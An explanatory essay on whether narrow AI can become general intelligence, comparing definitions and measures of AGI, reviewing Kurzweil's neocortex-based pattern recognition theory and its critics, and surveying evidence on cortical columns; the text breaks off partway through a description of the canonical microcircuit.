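# Can narrow AI become general intelligence? Neocortical and broader designs for AGI

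## What is narrow AI, and what would make a system general?

Narrow AI does well at one kind of task but cannot apply what it has learned to other kinds. Chess engines and programs that read electrocardiograms are both narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can solve problems in many domains, including unfamiliar ones, and apply knowledge from one to another. Researchers disagree about how narrow AI might lead to AGI. Some expect general intelligence to come from many copies of a single pattern-recognition design modelled on the neocortex (the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain). Others think a general system needs several different components, such as a learner, a memory, a reward system and a planner, or expect it to develop from many specialised systems.

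### Where the terms come from

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes narrow AI as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence "for specific tasks". His examples include software that routes email and phone calls, diagnoses electrocardiograms, lands aircraft and makes investment decisions. He contrasts this with "strong" AI, meaning AI at the human level. A narrow system may outperform every human at its task, but its ability is limited to that task.

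The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to Kurzweil in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He kept the contrast but replaced "strong AI" with "AGI", for reasons given in a summary of the paper by Proulx (2007). The philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. Goertzel also rejected "human-level AI", because humans may not have the smartest possible minds and it is hard to say where the human level lies.

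Two of his examples show what he thought narrow systems lacked. A chess program cannot apply its insights to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and a program that diagnoses kidney cancer is useless for gall-bladder cancer. A person who knew the first task in either pair would start the second with an advantage. Using what one learned in one task to do better in another is called transfer. Transfer varies in degree, and in principle an experimenter can measure it by comparing how quickly a system learns shogi after learning chess with how quickly it learns shogi without that experience.

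*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. The book's description of AGI requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. The last requirement is the most demanding, because a program could handle a thousand tasks its designers had listed in advance and still be unable to learn a new one.

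### Generality comes in degrees

Later definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models of that year were already AGI, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a very wide range of tasks. Much of this disagreement comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them.

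In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth). To score this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and weight each at 10% of a total score, where 100% would mean AGI.

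On this scale, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since appeared, so these totals only reflect AI as of 2025. GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total, because they show that a system can be far broader than a chess engine and still lack a basic ability that people have. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and none for storing new long-term memories.

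Adding up ten scores can hide a severe deficit. A system with nine perfect abilities and no capacity to store new memories would score 90%, which sounds nearly general, but a person with the same profile would need constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as sufficient ability across all the domains together, and compares models using a range of averages set by an exponent, *p*. Setting *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering it gives weak domains more influence. At *p* = 0, the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. GPT-5 therefore scores 57% on the ordinary average and 0% on the geometric mean. More testing would not settle which average to use, because how far strength in one ability can make up for absence in another is a judgement about what "general" means.

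*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), proposes a coarser but more influential scheme called "levels of AGI". It combines five levels of performance with two of breadth, narrow and general. Narrow systems perform a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
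|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

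The bottom row shows why it helps to separate the two quantities. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, does this one job better than the world's top scientists, but getting even better at it would not move AlphaFold one column to the right. The grid also explains the disagreement over language models. Morris and colleagues accept that the models of 2023 were broad, but reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth counts only if the models also perform well.

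Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade generality in five steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they objected to the DeepMind scheme because its two columns treat breadth as a matter of yes or no, and that they based their own steps on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Their objection seems right, since a system that plays fifty board games is more general than one that plays only chess, even though it is still some way from general intelligence. Some researchers go further and hold that no intelligence, including human intelligence, is general in an absolute sense. The definitions above can still be used if that is true, because they require only human breadth.

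### Three readings of "narrow AI becomes general"

People who say narrow AI will become general may mean any of three processes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One process is self-widening, in which a single system extends its own range. The kidney-cancer program, for example, would learn to diagnose other organs as it encountered them in its work. This requires the system to transfer what it has learned to new tasks and to keep learning after its makers have finished training it. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage matters most here, because a system that cannot retain what it encounters has little it can use to extend its range.

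In retraining, by contrast, engineers apply the method that produced a narrow system to more data, more tasks or a larger network, and get a new system that is general. The old system stays narrow, so only the line of research "becomes" general. The end product is a general-purpose model, a single trained network that people use for many kinds of task.

Engineers might instead combine many narrow systems through orchestration, in which a controller splits a task into parts, sends each part to a suitable specialist and puts the results together. None of the specialists has to apply what it has learned to a new domain. Whether the result counts as one intelligence depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools and modules, partly because the human brain also has specialised modules. They concede that the intelligence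 one credits to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

A general method can produce narrow systems, as DeepMind's AlphaZero shows. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes one program design for Go, chess and shogi. The design combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead along the most promising lines. The network learned by playing against itself, without human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that this design beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. But a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

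Ten years after Goertzel's paper, one method could move easily from chess to shogi, but no chess program had carried its insights over to another game. The 2017 paper reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against some 70 million for its opponent Stockfish. This suggests that much of AlphaZero's strength came from what its network had learned about chess, which is not carried over when the game changes. AlphaZero is therefore encouraging evidence for retraining, though only across three board games with fixed rules and a clear winner, and it is no evidence for self-widening.

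### The brain in outline

Arguments about whether one design could be enough for general intelligence are based largely on the neocortex, with replies drawn from the rest of the brain. Readers need to know only a few parts of the anatomy to follow them.

- The neocortex is the folded, mostly six-layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and is involved in perception, language and planning.
- Its layers lie parallel to the surface. They differ in the types of neuron they contain and in where those neurons send and receive signals.
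- A cortical column is a narrow vertical group of neurons running through the layers, which some neuroscientists propose as the repeating unit of the whole sheet. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes a smaller version, the minicolumn, built around a chain of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex.
- The thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, passes most sensory signals on to the neocortex and carries signals between cortical areas.
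- The hippocampus, on the inner side of each temporal lobe, is needed to form new memories of events and places.
- The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons beneath the cortex that help to select actions and to learn from reward.
- The cerebellum, at the back and underneath, adjusts movement and timing. *Small but Mighty* makes the case that it contributes to thought as well.
- The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and keeps breathing, heartbeat and wakefulness going.
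- The hypothalamus, a small region below the thalamus, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and so supplies many of an animal's basic drives.

Textbooks and papers usually put the number of neurons in the whole human brain at 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that this figure comes from the brains of only four men, and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other whole-brain study he could find, of five elderly women, suggests a figure between 61 and 73 billion. He found no clear explanation for the gap.

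A machine that copied only the neocortex would copy most of the brain's volume but leave out roughly four-fifths of its neurons. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* reports that the neocortex fills about four-fifths of the brain and the cerebellum about one-eighth. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the cerebral cortex, which in humans is nearly all neocortex, 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total, but notes that three separate studies found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. *Small but Mighty* puts the cerebellum's count at over 50 billion. These counts don't show whether the omission matters, because nobody knows how many of the omitted neurons general intelligence requires.

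### Three claims about the neocortex

The case for a neocortical route to AGI contains three claims that both supporters and critics tend to run together.

1. The uniformity claim: the whole neocortex runs one learning algorithm, and its areas differ mainly in what they are connected to.
2. The sufficiency claim: that algorithm, given enough scale and data, would yield general intelligence without other kinds of component.
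3. The necessity claim: a general AI must work on the principles of the neocortex.

*Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (Barsotti, Correia and Cardona, 2021) recounts that the neocortex looks much the same all over, which led researchers to propose that one basic circuit repeats throughout it. Even if they were right, that would not show that the circuit is enough for general intelligence, or that general intelligence requires it. Without a hippocampus or basal ganglia to work with, the neocortex might learn to recognise almost anything and still be unable to form a lasting memory of yesterday or decide what to do next. Other algorithms might also produce general intelligence, because the fact that evolution found one does not rule out others.

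As worded, the sufficiency claim depends on uniformity, because it refers to "that algorithm", but its substance could be true even if uniformity were false. For example, the neocortex might run three different algorithms, one of which, scaled up on a computer, would produce general intelligence by itself. Necessity could still fail in that case, because there might be other ways to produce general intelligence.

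The necessity claim could be true even if the other two were false. General intelligence might require several cortical principles, along with a reward system and a separate memory. How plausible the claim seems depends partly on how AGI is defined. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity, which makes comparison with the brain part of the definition. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by how it does it. They take the success of transformers, the network design behind today's language models, as a sign that strictly brain-based processes are "not inherently necessary". That inference is fair but was not conclusive when they made it, because by their own grading the transformers of 2023 had reached only the lowest level of AGI. Kurzweil and Goertzel, who framed the older debate, did not commit themselves to necessity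 either. Kurzweil made the more modest claim that understanding the brain would expand the toolkit for building AI, and in one of Goertzel's scenarios for the future, AI quite unlike a human mind reaches the human level first.

Each claim is also tested by different evidence. Close study of cortical tissue could refute uniformity but would not affect necessity, which a single general system built on other principles would refute. Sufficiency is the hardest to test, because the only direct way to confirm it is to build the learner and scale it up, and if that fails, its defenders can always argue that the scale was too small.

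## Why might scaled-up pattern recognition be enough?

Nobody has built a complete artificial neocortex, so supporters of the sufficiency claim have to infer what one could do from the structure and history of the natural one. The strongest form of their argument has three steps.

1. The neocortex looks much the same everywhere, so it probably runs one learning algorithm.
2. Evolution made humans cleverer than other mammals largely by giving them more neocortex.
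3. A machine that runs the same algorithm with more units should therefore be more intelligent, and with enough units it should match or exceed a person.

The argument leans heavily on the second step, because uniformity alone gives no reason to expect that more neocortex would mean more intelligence.

### From similar tissue to a single algorithm

The argument starts with a 1978 essay by Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he had lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons one above another responded to the same kind of stimulation from the same part of the body, while neurons a short distance to the side could respond to a different kind. He called these vertical groups columns. In 1978 he proposed that columns throughout the neocortex perform the same basic operation. On this view, a visual area is visual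 only because its signals come from the eyes, and an auditory area would have learned to see if it had received those signals instead.

Similar appearance is reasonable evidence of similar function, but it doesn't prove it. Two computer chips that look identical can run different programs, and a stained slice of cortex does not show how strongly its neurons affect one another.

Kurzweil also cites evidence about function in *About The Author*, a self-interview on the website for his book *How to Create a Mind*. He notes that in people blind from birth, V1, a brain region that normally detects edges and shading, helps process language. If V1 could only run an algorithm for vision, we would expect it to stay idle in these people.

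The size of the genome gives another reason to expect repetition. Kurzweil estimates that the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and that the neocortex contains 300 million pattern-recognising modules. Even 100 million bytes would leave less than three bits for each module. Genes must therefore specify designs that the growing brain repeats, rather than specifying every module separately. But this doesn't show that there is only one design, since two hundred designs of 100,000 bytes each would take up just 20 million bytes.

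### Prediction as the common operation

Mountcastle proposed that a common operation exists but left open what it is. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, suggested an answer in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In his "memory-prediction framework", the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next.

George and Hawkins's (2008) patent application, *Methods, Architecture, and Apparatus for Implementing Machine Intelligence and Hierarchical Memory Systems*, describes a machine version of the basic unit. Each unit receives a sequence of patterns, compares it with sequences it has stored, and outputs another pattern. The units form a hierarchy, so each level's output becomes the next level's input.

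A familiar tune shows how this would work. Low-level units recognise individual notes and pass them upwards. After a few notes, a higher unit matches them to the start of a stored sequence. It then passes up a single signal, which Hawkins calls a name, and sends down a prediction of the next note. If the right note arrives, nothing more needs to travel up, because the name already covers it. If the pianist plays a wrong note, the details of the mismatch travel upwards until they reach a level with a stored sequence that fits them. Higher levels therefore change more slowly than lower ones, so the name of the tune can stay the same for minutes while the notes change several times a second.

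Hawkins assigned these jobs to particular layers of the cortex. Signals from below arrive in layer 4 and travel to layers 2 and 3, where they meet expectations that have come down through layer 1. If the framework is right, experimenters should find some neurons in sensory areas that become active before an expected stimulus arrives, and "name" neurons that stay active for as long as a familiar pattern lasts. Finding them would support the framework only modestly, because other theories of the brain also involve anticipation.

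Hawkins's framework also relies on parts of the brain outside the neocortex. The thalamus delays signals so that one moment can be linked to the next, and the hippocampus sits at the top of the hierarchy and stores events that no lower level predicted. *On Intelligence* therefore supports the uniformity claim better than the sufficiency claim.

### Kurzweil's pattern recognisers

Kurzweil developed a similar idea in more detail in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and called it the pattern recognition theory of mind. Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* reports that he wrote a paper at 14 proposing that the brain is essentially a pattern recogniser.

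In an interview for Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he summed up the theory as "neocortex is neocortex" and acknowledged that it went against the spirit of much neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. His basic unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons, much smaller than a cortical column. Each module recognises one pattern.

- A recogniser receives signals from the recognisers below it, each of which stands for one part of its pattern. It also receives signals from above, which make it easier or harder to trigger depending on the context.
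- It stores a list of the parts in order. For each part it also stores how important that part is, how large it should be and how much its size can vary. In speech, "size" means how long a sound lasts.
- It sends a signal upwards when the parts it has received make its pattern probable. It sends signals downwards to the recognisers for any parts that are still missing.

Kurzweil illustrates this with someone reading the printed word APPLE. The lowest-level recognisers respond to single strokes. Two diagonals and a crossbar together trigger the recogniser for A, an upright stroke and a loop trigger the one for P, and so on. The recogniser for the whole word takes the five letters as input. Once it has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal down to the recogniser for E, which can then respond to weaker evidence than usual.

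Simple arithmetic shows how much context can help. Suppose the bottom bar of the E in APPLE has faded, so that the marks on the page fit an F twice as well as an E. If E is a hundred times as likely as F after APPL, the combined odds are 100 × ½, or 50 to 1, in favour of E, and the reader sees an E. Context would do less to separate E from Y, because APPLY is also a word, so the reader would have to rely on the strokes. Kurzweil makes the general point in *How to Create a Mind* (2012): "This expectation influences what we actually perceive."

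Forte Labs' *A Pattern Recognition Theory of Mind*, a summary of the book, explains that the hierarchy lies in how the recognisers connect rather than in physically stacked levels, because the neocortex is only one column thick. According to Kurzweil, the neocortex builds this hierarchy from experience rather than inheriting it, and the same kind of recogniser that responds to a crossbar can, many levels higher, respond to irony or beauty.

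That last claim is much bolder than the account of reading. Letters have a few parts that usually appear in a fixed order, whereas irony has no obvious parts, and Kurzweil's worked example gives little idea of what an irony recogniser would store.

Some of his evidence comes from thought experiments. People can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to say it backwards, which he takes as a sign that the brain stores memories as ordered sequences. The difficulty does suggest that people learn the alphabet as a sequence, but it is weaker evidence about memories that nobody rehearses in order, such as what someone knows about a friend.

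### Why he chose hidden Markov models

To turn the theory into software, Kurzweil chose the hierarchical hidden Markov model, a method from his own work on speech recognition. An ordinary Markov model is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. In a hidden Markov model, an observer cannot see the states, only the signals they produce. For a speech recogniser, the hidden states are the sounds the speaker meant to make, and the signals are measurements of the sound wave.

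The program works backwards from the signals to the states. If the hidden states are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the signals are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the probability of a particular sequence of both is:

P(s₁) × P(x₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(x₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂) × P(x₃ | s₃) × …

Here P(x₁ | s₁) is the probability of the first signal given the first state. The program looks for the sequence of states that maximizes this product, given the signals it has received.

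The method handles variation in speed well. A state can lead back to itself, and if it does so with probability *a*, it lasts for 1/(1 − *a*) steps on average. A vowel therefore lasts five steps on average if *a* is 0.8 and ten if *a* is 0.9, though any single vowel can be shorter or longer. This lets one model recognise a word whether someone says it quickly or slowly. Kurzweil wanted the size and size-variability settings in his recognisers to do something close to this.

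In the hierarchical version, one state can stand for a whole model at the level below. For example, the state for the word "apple" stands for a model of its sounds, and each sound stands for a model of smaller acoustic pieces. The method therefore has the main features Kurzweil attributes to the neocortex: ordered lists, nested levels and decisions based on probability.

Kurzweil goes further in the self-interview, describing the mathematics of the neocortex as "very similar" to these models. He admits an important difference, which is that the pattern of connections is largely fixed in most hierarchical hidden Markov models, whereas the brain builds its own hierarchy. He planned to let the hierarchy organise itself and to tune its settings with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to a program and keep the versions that work best.

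### Are there really 300 million recognisers?

Kurzweil's best-known number is his estimate of 300 million pattern recognisers in the neocortex. He multiplies half a million cortical columns by 60,000 neurons per column to get 30 billion neurons, then divides by 100 neurons per recogniser.

The division is correct, but 30 billion neurons is well above modern estimates. The usual count of 16 billion gives 160 million recognisers, and the range across studies gives 102 to 210 million. The figure of 100 neurons per recogniser is also uncertain, since Kurzweil describes it as a rough estimate. If the true number were 50, the modern count would bring the total back up to 320 million.

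So the figure of 300 million comes from an assumed module size and an outdated neuron count. The theory does not depend on having 300 million recognisers instead of 160 million.

The number of recognisers matters more in the third step of the argument, where Kurzweil estimates that a machine would need about 10¹⁴ calculations per second and 20 billion bytes of memory. Spread over 300 million recognisers, that is roughly 330,000 calculations per second and 67 bytes each. According to Kurzweil, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, IBM's Sequoia, already managed about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times his estimate.

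If those estimates were right, a lack of computing power could not have been the only obstacle. Kurzweil partly agreed. He noted that AI researchers rarely had access to the biggest machines, but he also said AI had not reached the human level because programs could not yet build their own hierarchies and nobody had educated them well enough. He thought that even a perfect copy of the neocortex would do nothing useful until it had learned from experience. His argument for scale therefore assumed that someone would also find the right way for programs to learn.

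### Did more neocortex make humans intelligent?

Kurzweil's evolutionary argument starts with the advantage the neocortex gave early mammals. It let them learn a complicated new skill within days. When circumstances changed and one member of a species stumbled on a way to cope, others could copy it, and the skill could spread through the population without genetic change. Kurzweil thinks this helped mammals take over after the mass extinction about 65 million years ago, when many species without a neocortex died out.

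In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil argues that the neocortex was so advantageous that evolution kept enlarging it. He puts the rate of growth at roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years. Humans then gained a larger forehead, which made room for more prefrontal cortex, the area at the very front of the brain. He calls this extra quantity of cortex the main factor that made language, art and science possible.

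Kurzweil (2013) argues in *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from *How to Create a Mind*, that the skull limits people to about 300 million pattern recognisers, while a neocortex running on remote computers could use billions or trillions. A reviewer on the website Fourmilab also finds the engineering attractive, because if the brain consists of huge numbers of tiny identical parts, emulating all of it should become feasible as computing power grows.

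This is a serious argument because it explains how a fairly small change in design could produce a large change in ability. But it has several weaknesses.

As the neocortex grew, our ancestors also developed different bodies, longer childhoods and more complicated societies. Kurzweil's own account of copying suggests that a group of learners can achieve much more than one learner with the same brain. People with essentially modern brains lived for many tens of thousands of years without writing or science, so extra cortex cannot have been enough to produce those inventions, though it may have been necessary.

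Brain size is also a poor guide across species. Kurzweil, in *Another Formula for Intelligence*, remarks that the brains of dolphins and elephants are arguably more extensive than ours. A supporter of the scaling argument could reply that the number of cortical neurons, or how they connect, matters rather than brain size. That may be right, but the argument then needs to specify what must increase, if not simply the amount of tissue.

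Finally, the evidence covers a much smaller range than the prediction. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while going from 300 million recognisers to a trillion is a more than 3,000-fold increase. Ability might keep rising over that range, level off, or stop rising until something else in the design changes.

### Kurzweil's own design has other parts

Kurzweil argues that one algorithm explains the neocortex, but in *How to Make a Mind* he writes that the ideal system would combine his kind of pattern recognition with precisely coded scientific knowledge. He compares the result to a person with a computer.

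Kurzweil's design also includes a critical-thinking module that would constantly check stored ideas against one another. When it found a contradiction, it would search for evidence that one idea was wrong, or for a broader idea that made sense of both. Another module would take open questions in one field and search other fields for solutions. Kurzweil also wants the system to work through several lists at once to produce structured thought, and notes that people can handle only about four at a time.

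Most of these additions are meant to improve on the human brain, so recognisers could still be enough for human-level intelligence without them. But Kurzweil writes that people's goals come from pleasure and fear centres in what he calls the old brain, the parts that existed before mammals evolved. An artificial neocortex would need someone to give it a purpose. His position is therefore weaker than the claim that scaled-up pattern recognition is enough, since he relies on it for understanding but on other components for goals.

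### The reviewers' objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2012), in *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, a review for *The New Yorker*, questioned where the theory had come from. Kurzweil had promised to reverse-engineer the brain to improve AI, but Marcus thought he had instead presented the software his companies had built as a theory of the mind. *Prospect*'s *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* (2013) made the same complaint more sarcastically, noting the "happy coincidence" that the neocortex turns out to work like Kurzweil's voice-recognition program.

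A paper Kurzweil wrote as a teenager complicates this charge. He seems to have believed that the brain was a pattern recogniser well before he built speech software, so the general idea did not come from his products. But it did not come from modern neuroscience either, and his choice of hidden Markov models clearly reflects his engineering experience. These origins don't make the theory false, but its resemblance to the software is no evidence for it, since Kurzweil designed both.

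Marcus's more damaging objection is that Kurzweil didn't test his theory. He never built a working model of it to compare with human behaviour, and he didn't derive predictions that other theories would not make. Almost anything an animal does can be described as recognising patterns in a hierarchy. Marcus points out that rodents presumably recognise patterns this way too, but they don't talk. Kurzweil could answer that rodents have too few recognisers, but he doesn't estimate how many are needed for language, so the answer can't be checked. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel objected to the word "theory" for the same reason.

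Marcus also found the idea less original than Kurzweil suggested. He compared it to the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and to the later system that Hawkins built on his own theory. Kurzweil had said that his model differed from Hawkins's mainly in the settings for each input, especially size and size variability, but Marcus did not think this was much of a difference.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch reviewed the book for *Science* in 2013, and Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* reprints excerpts. Koch found basic anatomical mistakes in the book, such as confusing the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, with cortex. He also wrote that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, not "billions of identical LEGO blocks".

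The mistakes make Kurzweil a less reliable guide to the brain, but they don't refute his central idea. The variety of cells doesn't refute it by itself either, because a module could contain many types of neuron and still repeat across the whole neocortex. The case for uniformity would be weaker if the mixture of cells, or the way they connect, differed between areas in ways that changed what those areas compute. Koch's complaint that Kurzweil underrates the basal ganglia's contribution to thought is more of a problem for the claim that scaled-up pattern recognition is enough.

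The philosopher Colin McGinn, writing in *The New York Review of Books*, argued that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out other parts of mental life, including imagination, reasoning, intention, pain and mood. He also objected to Kurzweil's habit of describing neurons as if they could see and shout, a habit also criticised in *Prospect*. Saying that a group of neurons "recognises" a face seems to explain how a person recognises one, but it leaves unexplained how the neurons do it.

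A supporter of the theory can drop that language without losing much. Engineers can specify which inputs make a module fire without claiming that the module understands anything. McGinn's list is harder to answer. Kurzweil would say that reasoning is a search through stored patterns, but his worked examples are mostly about perceiving letters and sounds.

### Kurzweil's replies and his turn to neural networks

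The self-interview also responds to two similar criticisms. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had written that systems such as IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, were brittle and could not generalise outside their own areas. Kurzweil replied that Watson's areas included the whole of Wikipedia. His reply shows that Watson had broad knowledge, but not whether it could apply its abilities to a new kind of task, which was Allen's question.

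When critics called Watson's answers mere statistics, Kurzweil replied that the brain also resolves ambiguity by weighing probabilities. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks statistical methods can never amount to understanding. But Watson isn't good evidence for a single algorithm, because, as Marcus points out, it combined statistical analysis with many other systems, some of them based on symbolic logic. Kurzweil also describes it as hundreds of interacting subsystems.

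Kurzweil's confidence in his theory of the neocortex has varied. Marcus quotes Kurzweil's book, in which he calls his model "the only possible model" that fits the evidence. In a video that Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil There's a Blueprint for the Master Algorithm in Our Brains* describes, Kurzweil repeats that 300 million modules share one algorithm, but adds that he "would not claim that we understand it fully".

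The larger change concerns software. In 2012 Kurzweil was unenthusiastic about neural networks, which consist of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, but he soon found a place for them in his theory. In a 2013 interview that Knowen's *Ray Kurzweil* reposts, he says he would call deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, "hierarchical learning". Later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he credits such networks with all the most spectacular recent advances in AI and describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex.

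He argues that layers and cheap computing made the difference. Each unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A single layer of such units cannot perform some very simple tasks, such as "exclusive or", where a unit should fire only if exactly one of its two inputs is on.

To prove this, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the connection strengths and *t* the threshold. The unit has to fire when only the first input is on, so *w*₁ > *t*, and when only the second is on, so *w*₂ > *t*. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. Adding the first two conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, which is at least *t*. The unit will therefore fire when both inputs are on, when it should stay silent.

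A second layer solves the problem. One unit in the first layer fires if at least one input is on, and another fires only if both are. A unit in the second layer fires if the first unit does and the other doesn't. All three are the same kind of unit, so the new ability comes entirely from how they are arranged. This illustrates, on a small scale, Kurzweil's argument that identical simple parts can do more when someone organises them into levels. The example doesn't show that a network will learn the right connections, or that enough layers would produce general intelligence.

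Kurzweil recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network called the Perceptron, told him in 1964 that adding layers would make it more general. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what one-layer networks could not do, and funding largely stopped. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having tried adding layers. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a given sum could buy grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, which made networks of a hundred layers practical.

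He also explains why the main alternative, writing rules by hand, did not scale as well. With *n* rules, there are 2*ⁿ* − 1 combinations of one or more rules that might go wrong. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. If even a tiny fraction of them cause trouble, each correction starts to create new mistakes elsewhere. A network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to anticipate these combinations, but its makers may be unable to explain how it reached an answer.

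These developments weaken part of Marcus's case. In 2012 he argued that hierarchical pattern recognisers worked well only in narrow domains, and cited a Google network that had learned to detect cats from ten million YouTube videos but scored only 15.8% at sorting images into 20,000 categories. That was already far better than the 0.005% expected from random guessing if the categories were equally common. Layered networks have since learned to write essays and computer code, so his view that such systems could not come close to handling language has not held up as a practical forecast.

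But their success does not support Kurzweil's account of the neocortex. In 2012 he argued that AI systems that imitated the brain, such as his hidden Markov models, must be precisely equivalent to it mathematically, because otherwise they would not work so well. Deep networks use different mathematics and work much better, so by the same reasoning they should be the ones equivalent to the brain. The reasoning is unreliable if it supports whichever method is currently most successful. Kurzweil also notes that researchers devised neural networks before they knew in any detail how biological ones are organised, which suggests that progress in AI has depended less on copying the neocortex than his theory implied.

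## Is the neocortex one circuit repeated?

In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at MIT, distinguished three things that might be the same throughout the neocortex.

- **A common computation.** Every area processes its signals in the same way from moment to moment.
- **A common learning rule.** Experience changes the connections in every area in the same way, although the areas may end up doing very different jobs.
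- **A common interface.** Areas exchange signals in a shared format, but may differ in everything else.

Marblestone found the common interface the most plausible and the common computation the least plausible. The uniformity claim is mainly about the learning rule, and a shared rule doesn't imply a shared computation. For example, programmers usually train every layer of an artificial neural network by the same rule, but one layer may end up detecting edges while another detects faces.

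### From columns to a canonical microcircuit

Mountcastle's repeating unit was the column, a physical structure with a width. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) argue that neuroscientists should stop treating the column as the building block of the neocortex, because seven decades of research have not solved three problems with it.

One problem is that nobody can find the edges of the repeated unit. In cortex that handles touch, responses change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, but stained tissue has no matching boundaries. Mountcastle later turned to the much thinner minicolumn, assuming that its neurons connect more strongly with each other than with their neighbours. But in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), 90% of a minicolumn's synapses (junctions between neurons) are with cells more than 100 micrometres outside it.

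Many areas also don't respond in columns. The primary auditory cortex contains maps of various features of sound, but they often occupy only some of the layers.

Finally, columns vary between species and individuals with no obvious effect on what the animals can do. Rats and squirrels have no columns that group neurons by preferred line angle, even though their individual neurons are highly selective for it. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns that group neurons by preferred eye.

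Minicolumns are not universal either. Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022), in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, stained V1 tissue from nine species and looked for long vertical bundles of nerve fibres. They found full minicolumns in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs, but only shorter bundles in rats, mice, ferrets, pigs and a hedgehog. The human samples had 314 to 422 minicolumns per square millimetre, while the chimpanzee and gorilla samples had more than 1,200, so these densities do not support the idea that humans are cleverer because their minicolumns are more densely packed. The number of bundles in the whole of V1 was closely related to how sharply a species sees, so the bundles may well matter for vision.

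None of this refutes uniformity, because a circuit can repeat without having edges. Many researchers now prefer to talk about a canonical microcircuit, a wiring diagram that specifies which types of neuron connect to which. In the version that Haueis and Margulies describe, signals take the following route:

1. The thalamus sends weak input to excitatory and inhibitory neurons in layer 4.
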